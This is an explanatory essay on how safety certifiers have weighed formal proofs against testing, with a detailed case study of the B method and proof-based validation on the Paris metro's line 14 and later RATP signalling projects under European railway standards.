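# How certifiers have weighed mathematical proof against testing evidence

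## What a test can show and what a proof can show

In software certification, a public authority or a body it recognises, called the certifier, decides whether a program may go into service where its failure could kill people or expose secrets. Aviation authorities do this for flight-control software, railway authorities for signalling, and national security agencies for products such as smart cards. They have to decide before the product is in use, without an accident record to consult, and mostly on evidence its developer has prepared.

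Most of the evidence certifiers receive comes from testing, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Some developers also offer a formal proof, which is a mathematical demonstration, now usually checked by machine, that a program has a stated property in every case the proof's assumptions cover. A developer earns certification credit when the certifier accepts a piece of evidence as meeting one of its objectives and asks for nothing further on that objective. Engineers and certifiers have disagreed for decades about how much credit a proof deserves and which tests it allows a developer to omit. Regulators of the most capable AI systems must now also decide what evidence to accept, and they can learn from the long record in aviation, railways and computer security.

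### Requirements, specifications and tests

A requirement states what a system must do for the people who depend on it, for example "the train stops before a red signal". Engineers turn it into a specification precise enough to check software against by test or proof. Aviation does this in stages, as *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements, and write source code to match. A compiler then translates the source code into the object code that the aircraft's computer executes.

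A unit test runs one small piece of code against its detailed design. An integration test runs several pieces together to find mismatches between them, and a system test runs the finished product against its requirements. A unit proof is a proof that a small piece of code meets its detailed requirements, used in place of unit tests for that code.

Testers also need a way to know when they have tested enough. One common measure is structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code the tests have run. A basic version counts the statements that ran, and stricter versions count the outcomes of each decision. If a line never runs even though the testers have worked through every requirement, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line serves no purpose. Code with full coverage can still have faults, because a line can give the right answer on one input and the wrong answer on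 another.

Coverage figures mean little for a proof, because a proof covers all inputs at once. But as Brown and colleagues point out, a developer can prove that the software meets every listed requirement and still have forgotten to list one.

### A proof about two lines of code

Take a routine that receives two whole numbers, low and high, and returns a number between them:

```
s := low + high
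m := s / 2, rounded down
```

The caller must ensure that low ≤ high, which is the routine's precondition. The routine must then ensure that low ≤ m ≤ high, which is its postcondition. Together, these conditions form the specification.

Suppose the precondition holds, so low ≤ high. Adding low to both sides gives 2·low ≤ low + high, and adding high to both sides gives low + high ≤ 2·high. After the first line, then, s lies between 2·low and 2·high, and halving gives low ≤ s/2 ≤ high. Rounding down cannot take the result above high, and it cannot take it below low because low is a whole number. The result therefore lies between low and high, as the postcondition requires.

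The argument used a halfway condition on s, which a general rule allows. The notation {P} A {Q} means that if P holds before A runs, Q holds afterwards. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) state the rule in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* as {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together give {P} A; B {R}. Proof tools apply rules like this many thousands of times.

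On a computer with 32-bit integers there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ permitted pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take some 290 years. The proof covers them in a paragraph, but only on the assumption that whole numbers can grow without limit. The largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1,500,000,000, their sum does not fit; on most machines it wraps round to a negative number, and m comes out as −647,483,648. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption is false on the machine. The developer can fix this by adding "low + high fits in 32 bits" to the precondition, but then has to show that every caller meets the longer condition.

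The specification is also weak, because a routine that always returned `low` would satisfy it but be useless to anyone who wanted the midpoint.

Even a flawless proof with true assumptions holds for the running system only if the trusted base works, which typically includes the proof tool, the compiler and the hardware. For seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware), Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware, and proved the rest. Later work extended the proof to the binary code, so seL4 users no longer have to trust the compiler. Such work supplies property preservation, which is evidence that properties proved for the source code still hold for the compiled code. The project's current list, seL4's *What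 the Proofs Assume*, still includes the assumptions that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions.

An engineer learns little from a failed proof attempt compared with a failed test. No tool can decide the correctness of every program, so a proof attempt can fail even when the program is correct. Huang and colleagues describe the daily routine as trying, failing, adjusting the program or the specification, and trying again.

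### Three families of methods

Brown and colleagues count an analysis as formal only if it is sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it may be false. A sound method may still raise false alarms or reach no answer. They sort the methods into three groups.

In theorem proving, a person uses a tool to help build a chain of deductions from the program to the property, as the midpoint argument did on a small scale. The chain can be very hard to find but is easy to check, so the part of the tool that people have to trust can be small. The seL4 project chose its proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, partly for this reason. Theorem proving can establish almost any property that someone can state precisely, but it takes a lot of labour. Huang and colleagues list about 31 person-years for seL4, a kernel of somewhat more than 10,000 lines.

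Model checking treats the system as a collection of states with permitted moves between them, and explores every state the system can reach. An engineer might ask whether two conflicting railway signals can ever both show green. If they can, the tool prints the sequence of steps that leads there, which helps the engineer find the fault. The number of states limits the method. A hundred on/off variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and although the tools can handle many states together, a large enough model is still too much for them.

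Abstract interpretation in effect runs a program on rough descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. To check for division by zero, a tool might record only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, so dividing by it is safe. If a and b are both positive, a − b could still be zero, so the tool warns about dividing by it, even where the rest of the program guarantees that a is larger than b. The method takes little human effort for each program and suits general faults such as overflow, but someone has to review the false alarms.

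### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

exp(−rt).

A tester who wants 99% confidence that a program's failure rate is no worse than r needs a failure-free run long enough that a program failing at rate r would have at most a 1% chance of completing it without failure. Setting exp(−rt) = 0.01 gives the minimum run time, t = ln(100)/r, or about 4.6/r.

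| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Years, for one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 46,000 | 5 |
| 1 in a million hours | 4.6 million | 525 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

Running a thousand copies in parallel reduces the last figure to 525 years. Even that is optimistic, because the formula holds only if test inputs occur as often as they will in service and the testers notice every failure. If the program fails and its developers repair it, they have a new program, and testing must start again.

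The last row matters because civil aviation uses that number. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, which formally did not cover software faults. They did not consider the figure excessive, because at that rate one system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

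In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, working for NASA, looked for a practical way to measure such reliability and found none. One method they considered was to track how a program's reliability improved as developers removed faults, then extrapolate. They fitted a curve to data from six experimental programs and estimated that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed before the curve reached the required level.

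The other hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, had found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Even if a similar experiment found fewer, it could not show that joint failures are rare enough for highly reliable systems. A rate of one joint failure in ten million hours is far too high for an airliner, but a century of testing would probably not reveal any.

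Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment can show whether formal verification or voting among multiple versions gives better software at these levels. This is awkward for proof as well, because the choice between the two methods has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. To conclude from the same test that the program's median life is a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed it before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a proof could justify such a belief, because a proof may contain an error, and a flawed proof is no guide to whether the true failure rate is tiny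 or enormous. They thought that combining proofs, tests and a good development process would help somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

Certifiers had already adapted to this problem. Aviation's software guidance asked for good engineering practice and set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures. Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice was an insufficient substitute. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. British nuclear guidance let nobody assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection.

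Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long test runs. Revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this eases the problem of time, but it moves the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that checks the test results are correct. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They had come to see good practice and proof as a different kind of evidence, which bears on the chance that a program contains no faults at all. Others have since built this idea into a formula for combining proof with test results.

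### The objection that a proof concerns a model

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known early attack on program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Their main complaint was that program proofs don't go through the social process that makes theorems trustworthy. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, use it and find the mistakes, but nobody would ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also made a logical argument, which has aged better, that no proof can cover every step from requirements to program, because requirements start out informal and programs are formal. A programmer whose tool prints "VERIFIED" still does not know how the program behaves outside the limits of its specification.

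The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes is always uncertain. On this view, nothing can guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

Fetzer's paper provoked many angry letters and some careful replies, which Barwise examined in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who worked on verification, answered that a logic gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that Fetzer's argument would rule out physics along with program proofs. They wanted accurate predictions and did not need certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides. They said that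 the verifiers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had missed that a proof, by showing that certain kinds of error are absent, can be good evidence without being a guarantee.

Barwise treated program proof as ordinary applied mathematics, whose reliability depends on how well the model fits the world. He thought the fit was rather good for the computer but much worse for its surroundings, because a model of the surroundings has to include unusual situations and the people who use the system. Many of the faults that reach users are mismatches between the model and these surroundings.

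The social objection has lost much of its force. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no real system would ever get the message "VERIFIED", but Huang and colleagues surveyed some thirty verified systems in use, where machines did the checking that no human reader would do. For the proprietary systems, they often had to rely on the developers' own accounts. Fetzer's point stands, but it applies to testing too, since a test can't establish with certainty how a system will handle future inputs. A certifier would most like to know how often the gap between model and machine causes trouble in practice, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

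## The Paris metro's Météor line: proof in place of unit tests

In the early 1980s line A of the RER, the regional railway that runs under Paris, was the most overloaded line in the city. RATP, the Paris transport authority, wanted a train every two minutes instead of every two and a half, which would raise capacity by a quarter and save the cost of another line. Conventional trackside signals did not allow trains to run so close together, so GEC Alsthom and two partner firms developed a train protection system called SACEM. Its on-board computer calculates the train's maximum safe speed and applies the emergency brake if the driver exceeds it.

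*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes SACEM as the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role. The study was funded by American and Canadian government bodies and included interviews with the supplier and RATP. RATP was a customer for the system and also had to certify its safety. Because nobody had done this for software before, a special committee of ten people from RATP, the national railway, the French civil aviation authority and universities reviewed the evidence.

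The validation team worked out 600 operating scenarios and ran lengthy tests and simulations, but Bonvoisin (2016) reports in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* that the system behaved unsafely in track trials after the validation stage had ended. Experts proved parts of the program by hand and found safety faults that the test campaigns had missed. They wrote a precondition and a postcondition for each procedure and proved the code against them. GEC Alsthom's engineers told Craigen and colleagues that they had turned to proof near the start of the project, not in response to the trials. They found the method effective but very cumbersome.

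The certification authorities then asked for a check on the postconditions themselves, according to Dehbonei and Mejia (1994) of GEC Alsthom in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*. Engineers wrote a new specification of the safety-critical modules in B, a formal method devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, and derived new postconditions from it, which were more complete than the old ones. Craigen and colleagues report fifteen to twenty differences between the two versions. In his
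 talk *B*, Pelhate (2001), the head of RATP's safety software workshop, said that the new specification and proof uncovered about twenty design and coding errors, and that the opening was delayed by a year as a result.

The formal work took 120,000 hours for about 9,000 lines of safety-critical code, or some 13 hours a line, and did not reduce the testing needed. Even so, Bonvoisin, who headed RATP's reliability and safety division, wrote that SACEM had shown no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation, and took the episode as a sign that proof might be superior to testing, although a test on real track had raised the alarm.

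### From an abstract model to Ada code

For its next project, RATP wanted the proof to come first. Line 14, called Météor during construction, would run driverless trains, and its control system would also have to protect conventional trains with drivers on the same track. In 1993 RATP began paying to turn GEC Alsthom's B software into an industrial product, Atelier B. In 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International (now part of Siemens), to use the B method for line 14's train protection software.

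A developer using B starts with an abstract model of what the software must do. The model consists of modules, each with some variables, some operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a condition on the variables that must hold at all times. Dehbonei and Mejia give an invariant for a train protection system:

```
current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed  ⇒  emergency_brake = TRUE
```

The arrow means "implies", so the formula means that whenever the train is going too fast, the emergency brake is on. For each operation, a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements the developer must prove. The main one is that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards.

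Suppose an operation only receives a new speed limit m from the track and stores it in `maximum_allowed_speed`. The tool produces the proof obligation by substituting m for the old limit in the invariant, so the developer must prove that the brake is on if `current_speed` is greater than m. The only available premise is the invariant for the old limit, which isn't enough. A train running at 60 km/h with the brake off satisfies the invariant under a limit of 80 but violates it if m is 50. The proof attempt fails, and the developer sees that the operation must also apply the brake when the current speed exceeds m. A tester would have found this mistake only by choosing a case in which the limit drops below the speed of a moving train.

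The developer then makes the model more concrete in steps, a process called refinement. The abstract model may use mathematical objects that programming languages lack, such as sets, and may leave choices open, such as the order of two actions. One step might replace a set of trains with a linked list, and another might fix the order of the actions. Each step adds proof obligations to show that the new version does only what the previous one permits. If these are proved at every step, the last version complies with the first.

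That last version uses a small subset of B that resembles an ordinary programming language but has no pointers or floating-point numbers. A translation program converts it into Ada, a language common in safety-critical software, so nobody writes the Ada by hand.

Pelhate restricts the method to sequential code that runs without interruption, which leaves out real-time behaviour and the basic software underneath the application. Someone must also translate the requirements, which are in French or English, into the abstract model. Lecomte, whose company ClearSy sells Atelier B, notes in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2009) that a requirement of two or three lines can become a full page of mathematics, and that checking the mathematics against the requirement depends on specialists and is highly prone to human error.

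### A processor that checks itself

A proof about source code still leaves the system dependent on the compiler and the hardware. Météor removed most of that dependence by using the Vital Coded Processor, which the SACEM engineers had already devised. It attaches a code to every value the computer handles. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, describes several components of this code, each aimed at a different kind of error.

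One component, the remainder when a number is divided by a key, catches arithmetic errors. If the key is 7, for example, 40 has remainder 5 and 25 has remainder 4. These remainders add up to 9, which leaves 2 when divided by 7, as does the correct sum, 65. If a faulty circuit returns 66, which leaves 3, the mismatch reveals the error. A key of 7 would miss about one random error in seven, but a forty-bit key would miss only about one in a trillion.

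The remainder doesn't reveal the error if the processor adds correctly but fetches the wrong variable. Each variable therefore also has a signature, a number that depends on its identity and on the operations that produced it. A date shows whether the value is from the current cycle or an earlier one, and further bookkeeping detects jumps to the wrong place in the program.

Before the software goes into service, a separate tool calculates from the source code the signature that a correct run must produce. Engineers store the result in permanent memory, and a controller compares it with the running program's signature. If the two signatures differ, the hardware puts the system into a safe state. A compiler error changes the signature just as a broken chip does, so RATP did not ask for a specially qualified compiler. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² per hour for the coded processor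 alone, and 10⁻⁹ once transmission between track and train is included. These figures cover hardware errors and exclude mistakes in the program's design.

The arrangement suits a metro, because a metro has a safe state: the controller can stop every train and cut the traction power.

A mistake already in the Ada source would also enter the reference signature, so the controller would not detect it. Errors in the translation from B to Ada therefore needed a separate safeguard. The supplier's account, *Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project* (Behm, Benoît and colleagues, 1999), describes the use of two independent translators, so that a mistake in one would normally show up as a difference between their outputs. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that separate teams make different mistakes, but the translators handled only a small subset of B that was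 close to Ada, which left less room for error than a full compiler would.

### Proving 27,800 lemmas

The safety software for line 14 ran on three kinds of computer: one for the whole line, one for each section of track, and one on board each automatic train. Its B model had 1,150 components and 115,000 lines. The tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations, which the engineers called lemmas, from the model.

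According to Behm and colleagues, Atelier B proved 81% of the lemmas automatically, and 92% after the engineers added their own rules. The engineers proved the remaining 2,254 interactively, choosing the steps for the tool to carry out.

The added rules were a weak point. A rule lets the prover draw a certain kind of conclusion, such as a ≤ c from a ≤ b and b ≤ c. An engineer in a hurry might add the rule that a·c ≤ b·c whenever a ≤ b, which is false when c is negative, and the prover would then accept false lemmas. When a rule turns out to be wrong, every lemma that relied on it needs another proof. If there is none, the engineers must look for a fault in the program.

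Nobody had developed Atelier B itself formally, so RATP checked its rules extensively. According to Lecomte, a second prover built on a different principle validated most of the rules, a committee proved the rest by hand, and a third, miniature prover checked the second. Outside experts also examined the main prover. RATP had about as many people verifying the process and its documents as the supplier had engineers producing software.

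### The tests that Matra dropped

Matra ran no unit tests on the software it generated from B, because the refinement proofs had already checked the code against its detailed design. It also ran no integration tests between B modules, because the proof obligations require every module to respect the preconditions of the operations it calls.

| Check | On line 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Unit tests of code generated from B | Dropped; proof obligations took their place |
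| Integration tests between B modules | Dropped; proof obligations took their place |
| Integration tests between B modules and other software | Kept |
| Functional tests against the requirements | Kept, by Matra and separately by RATP |
| Trials on the line | Kept |

Dehbonei and Mejia strongly supported the method but considered functional tests indispensable, since only a realistic scenario can show whether the software does what the customer asked for. Lecomte gives an example from another metro, which he does not name. Its automatic pilot had passed its proofs but could not stop a train at a platform because the specification was wrong.

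The permission to skip unit tests also depended on the translator. When ClearSy later built a controller for platform doors on line 13, engineers had to enter the program by hand through the graphical interface of a certified industrial controller. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) explains that they had to test the code in the usual way because, although they had proved the B model, no qualified translator linked it to the code. In these projects, certifiers gave credit for the combination of proof, translation and self-checking hardware, and gave less when a developer lacked one of the three.

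The credit given to proof was also rather modest, because a developer can prove that code complies with its detailed design without proving anything about collisions. According to a 2024 talk abstract on Atelier B's website, a number of industrial projects have few high-level properties to verify, and in those projects proof mainly replaces unit testing.

### What the supplier found and what RATP found

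Behm and colleagues reported that after the proofs were complete, nobody found a bug in the 86,000 lines of proved Ada code, whether in functional validation, in tests on the line or in service. Lecomte repeated the claim in 2007 and 2009, adding each time that the software was still at version 1.0.

RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, using different methods from the supplier's. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports the results. The RATP team read the specifications critically, listed the safety properties that each function had to satisfy, and built its own model of each function in a notation other than B. It used these 23 models and its experience to derive more than 5,000 tests, which it ran on the real equipment connected to a simulated railway. It also used the models to determine the expected results.

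The team made 400 criticisms of the specifications on safety grounds and recorded 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, over "3 versions in 3 different applications". It also found "a great many errors" in the data that describe the track.

Timing explains part of the conflict. The supplier's claim covers only the period after the proofs were finished. RATP's team worked during development, alongside the supplier's own validation, and counted 110 anomalies over several versions. A developer can generate and run Ada code from a B model before its proof is complete. Craigen and colleagues learned that GEC Alsthom gave up part of the proof on another train protection system to meet its deadlines. Some of RATP's anomalies may therefore belong to early versions with unfinished proofs. Three versions are also consistent with a "version 1.0" in service if Matra started numbering at the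 release.

The two sides may also have counted different things. To Matra, the supplier, a bug in proved software was a place where the code departed from its formal specification. RATP's testers recorded an anomaly when the equipment's behaviour differed from what their own model predicted or broke one of their safety properties. If Matra had faithfully coded a wrong specification, the testers would have recorded an anomaly that Matra would not have counted as a bug. The specifications had drawn 400 criticisms, so this could have happened in many places.

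The B proof did not cover all the software on the equipment. RATP's figure is for the safety-critical software "as a whole", and the computers also ran basic software for input, transmission and the coded processor, which Matra had not developed in B.

None of this settles whether Behm and colleagues were right. Their claim covered functional validation, and RATP was running functional tests. If even one of the 110 anomalies was a departure of fully proved code from its specification, the claim is false. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break the anomalies down by cause, severity or version, and Boulanger's later slides, *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, repeat the totals without a breakdown. In April 1998, six months before the line opened, Claude Hennebert, a senior figure at RATP, said that he had never seen anything like it and that "the software was almost perfect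 the first time", words which CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes as praise. The word "almost" suggests that someone had found a fault in the software.

Probably both accounts are roughly true, and most of the anomalies came from the specifications, early versions or software outside the proof. Even so, the supplier's account is misleading about how much the tests contributed. Boulanger and Gallardo state that Matra's final version corrected all the safety-critical anomalies, so some of the 110 evidently affected safety. A regulator who had read only the claim of zero bugs might have concluded that functional tests could be dropped, as unit tests had been.

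### Errors in the track data

The errors in the data are easier to explain. Matra kept the program separate from the description of the line, so that the same code could serve any track layout. The code and data together came to 150,000 lines of Ada, which means about 64,000 lines were data. The proof assumed certain facts about the layout and showed that the program was safe for any layout where they were true. It did not show that they were true of the line between Madeleine and the Bibliothèque François Mitterrand.

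RATP answered it by running the supplier's process backwards. One tool reconstructed the description of the line from the finished data and compared it with the original. This step alone turned up the "great many errors". A second tool checked properties that any correct layout should have, for example that each stretch of track connects to the next and that the permitted speed suits the point ahead that the train must not pass. It found real problems, as well as some acceptable layouts that nobody had planned for.

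A wrong entry in the data could have made the proved program unsafe even if every lemma was true. RATP has checked such data ever since, and later built a general tool for doing so, OVADO. It also built PERF, a tool for proving a supplier's finished software.

### In service

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that its software had never needed modification, and Boulanger, who had by then left RATP for a certification body, wrote that the line had run "without problem". Their statements agree with Lecomte's, but all three men had a stake in the project's success. Lecomte's company sells the proof tool, Bonvoisin's employer, RATP, had paid for the tool and imposed the method, and Boulanger had run the parallel tests.

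The claim that the software never changed is plausible because the line's layout was stored in the data, so Matra's successors could lengthen the line without changing the program. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* dates extensions to 2003 and 2007, and Lecomte still listed the software as version 1.0 in 2009. But each extension brought new data, and with them new assumptions to check.

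A clean record of this length is good evidence of reliability, but not of the extremely low failure rates that safety engineers aim for. The line opened with 19 trains, which would have accumulated a little over 4 million hours by early 2024 if they had all run day and night. By the formula for failure-free running, that supports 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about one in a million hours, which is a thousand times worse than one in a billion.

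The original system is no longer in use. RATP ordered its replacement in 2018, and Siemens Mobility reports that trains under the new control system carried their first passengers on 26 February 2024. Four months later, CLEARSY announced that the software originally developed with B "continues to guarantee the safety and reliability" of the line. The two statements can both be true only if Siemens carried B software over into the new system, which neither company states.

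## Railway standards, proofs made after the fact, and signalling failures

RATP could insist on proof for line 14 because it chose the method and had paid for the tool. Most European railways buy signalling software under a common standard, which has to suit both suppliers who prove their software and suppliers who only test it. From 2001 that standard was EN 50128, which the European committee for electrotechnical standards (CENELEC) has since replaced with EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023). National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards, although software developed under EN 50128 may still count as compliant.

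### What "highly recommended" means

Under EN 50716, a supplier must take more care the more harm a failure could do. Above a basic level there are four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For each stage of development, CENELEC provides a table of techniques and grades each technique for each level. These are the main entries for checking a single software component:

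| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Test coverage for code | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Dynamic testing means running the code. Static analysis means examining the code without running it, for example by tracing how data flow through it or by holding a design review.

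Suppliers must use mandatory techniques. They may leave out a highly recommended technique if they record why they used something else, and may leave out a recommended one without explanation.

Suppliers need not give reasons if they choose an approved combination of techniques. For components at SIL 3 and 4, both approved combinations include dynamic testing and test coverage, along with either formal proof or static analysis. The independent assessor must accept either combination and may check only that the supplier applied it correctly. Formal proof can therefore replace static analysis in these combinations, but not testing. For the finished program, functional and performance tests are mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and the table does not include formal proof.

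This is hard to reconcile with line 14, where proof replaced unit tests. In slides on the 2011 edition of EN 50128, Boulanger describes the same practice as common. EN 50716 allows some flexibility. A supplier may meet its coverage targets for components while testing larger assemblies, and under an annex on modelling, formal proofs can reduce the need for certain activities. A supplier can therefore argue that it tests its components as parts of larger assemblies, but not that a proof has made running the software unnecessary.

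Boulanger also listed questions that suppliers had trouble answering. One was whether a measure of how many properties they have proved replaces test coverage when proof replaces tests. Another was how to show that the properties cover the whole model. CENELEC leaves this largely to suppliers, who must define coverage criteria to suit their own modelling notation.

Formal methods have also become less prominent in the tables. The final draft of the 2011 edition gave them their own line under requirements, architecture and design, graded "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. In EN 50716 they are one of ten highly recommended ways to model software, and a supplier need choose only one, which could be data flow diagrams.

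A supplier that has not invested in proof therefore has little reason to start. Lecomte found that firms adopt formal methods only if a standard or a customer demands them, or if the methods make some process about ten times faster.

CENELEC grades artificial intelligence and machine learning "not recommended" at all four SILs, so a supplier who uses them must explain why. It objects mainly that nobody can analyse the structure of a trained model, so testers do not know what coverage they have achieved and cannot make up for gaps with static analysis. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes a draft amendment that would add guidance on AI but leave the fundamental technical requirements unchanged.

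### Why RATP could not simply ask for B

In the early 2000s RATP began renewing the signalling on its older metro lines and wanted proof there too. But only Alstom and Siemens used B, and European law required open competition for public contracts, so RATP could not require B. According to Bonvoisin, its tenders asked for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. EN 50128 weakened RATP's position further, because suppliers could comply with it through testing alone.

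Some suppliers offered software designed in SCADE, a graphical language for control programs, or with Petri nets, which are diagrams of a system's states and the transitions between them. Both are precise enough for tools to check a design for consistency and generate code from it, but using them does not prove that the program is safe.

RATP responded by separating proof from development. It commissioned a set of tools called Prover Certifier and gave it to two suppliers. Ansaldo used it on the trackside controller for line 3, and Thales used it on computers that prevent conflicting train routes on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Both companies developed their software as usual and proved properties of it afterwards. From 2010 RATP carried out such proofs itself and called the approach PERF, for "Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model".

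Bonvoisin's slides show that the proofs served two purposes. Those by Ansaldo and Thales went into the safety case, the structured argument for approving the system. RATP made its own proofs, on lines 5 and 13, for an internal safety assessment. French regulations already required an independent assessor, but RATP wanted to reach its own judgment. The suppliers still did their normal validation, so these later proofs gave the customer more evidence but did not replace any of the suppliers' tests.

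### How PERF works

PERF starts from the supplier's finished work, which may be source code in C or Ada, a SCADE design or a Petri net. A translator turns this work into a formal model of how the program's memory changes from one cycle to the next. Engineers add the safety requirements as formulas, for example that no train ever receives permission to travel beyond the rear of the train ahead. They also add a model of their assumptions about the surroundings, such as that a train cannot leave one stretch of track without entering a neighbouring one.

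The proof engine then searches for a case in which all the assumptions hold and a requirement fails. It uses a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. Any values it finds form a counterexample that shows, cycle by cycle, how the program could reach the unsafe state.

PERF uses a method called k-induction to prove that the requirement holds in every cycle, since a controller runs for years and a search of a few hundred cycles would leave the rest unchecked. The engine first shows that the requirement holds for the first k cycles. It then shows that whenever the requirement has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

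Suppose a program has two flags, A and B, which both start off and swap values in every cycle. The requirement is that B is never on. With k = 1 the proof fails, because B could be off while A is on, and the swap would then turn B on. With k = 2 it succeeds. If B is off in two successive cycles, A is off in the second, because it took B's value from the first. The next swap therefore leaves B off.

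Someone has to study each counterexample to find its cause. The one from the failed attempt with k = 1 starts with A on, a state the program can never reach, so it does not reveal a fault. Others arise because the engineers left out a true assumption about the railway, and some reveal real faults. An engineer who mistakes a real fault for a missing assumption may add an assumption that is false in the tunnel, and the proof will then succeed even though the trains are still in danger.

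PERF can catch some errors that a proof of code against its specification would miss, because a program that follows a wrong specification may break one of RATP's safety requirements. It gives no assurance about requirements that RATP left off its list.

Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, in time to fix them before the system entered service. By 2016, PERF had been used on the two Paris lines and in some work for outside clients. Bonvoisin headed the division responsible for this work, and he does not give the number of bugs, their severity or the tests that had missed them. His claim is believable because proof covers combinations of events that testers would be unlikely to try, but he gives no figure for faults that the proofs missed.

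He also estimates that replacing validation tests with such proofs cut the overall validation workload by about 25%. The first proof of a system took about as much work as conventional validation, because engineers had to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. The savings came when the supplier later changed the software and RATP could rerun the proof with little effort, so using proof might save no work on a system that never changed.

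### Proofs about data and whole systems

The tools that RATP had used to check line 14's track data were specific to that project and hard to maintain. In 2009 RATP redesigned OVADO, a tool first intended for line 13, so that it would work for any line.

OVADO evaluates rules written in B's mathematical language. Each rule selects certain items and states a condition they must meet. Lecomte describes a rule from similar tools that selects every signal in the area one route-setting computer controls, checks that the data link it to that computer, and prints an error for each signal that fails. Because the data are finite, OVADO can check every item by calculation. It also checks that the data are intact after conversion into the form the train-control computers use.

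People used to check this data by hand. According to Lecomte, they might have to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules while the data kept changing, which usually took more than six months. Once engineers have written the rules, a computer can run the checks in minutes. The rules can be wrong too, so other engineers read them and test them on data with deliberate errors.

CENELEC highly recommends formal proof of data at SIL 3 and 4, but neither of its approved combinations for preparing data includes it. A supplier can therefore choose one of those combinations and omit the proof without giving a reason, whereas functional testing of the data is mandatory at every level.

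Even with correct code and data, trains are safe only if the requirements on each part of the system are enough to keep the trains apart. ClearSy, Lecomte's company, addressed this problem for the new train control on the New York subway's Flushing line. It used Event-B, a relative of B that can describe equipment and operating procedures as well as software.

The engineers set out to extract the reasoning that had convinced the designers the system was safe. Suppose the conclusion is that two trains never collide. The premises might be that each train's reported position is accurate to within a known margin, that the controller leaves at least that margin between trains, and that every train can brake at a certain rate. The tool checks that the conclusion follows from the premises. Each premise then becomes a requirement that some computer, brake or human procedure must meet, and somebody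 must show separately that it does.

ClearSy had found single models of whole signalling systems long and unwieldy. For New York it wrote separate models of a page or two each, which a non-specialist could read. Lecomte dates the work on "line 7" to 2012 and on "Flushing" to 2014, though these are two names for the same line. Lecomte also says that reusing models halved the later effort.

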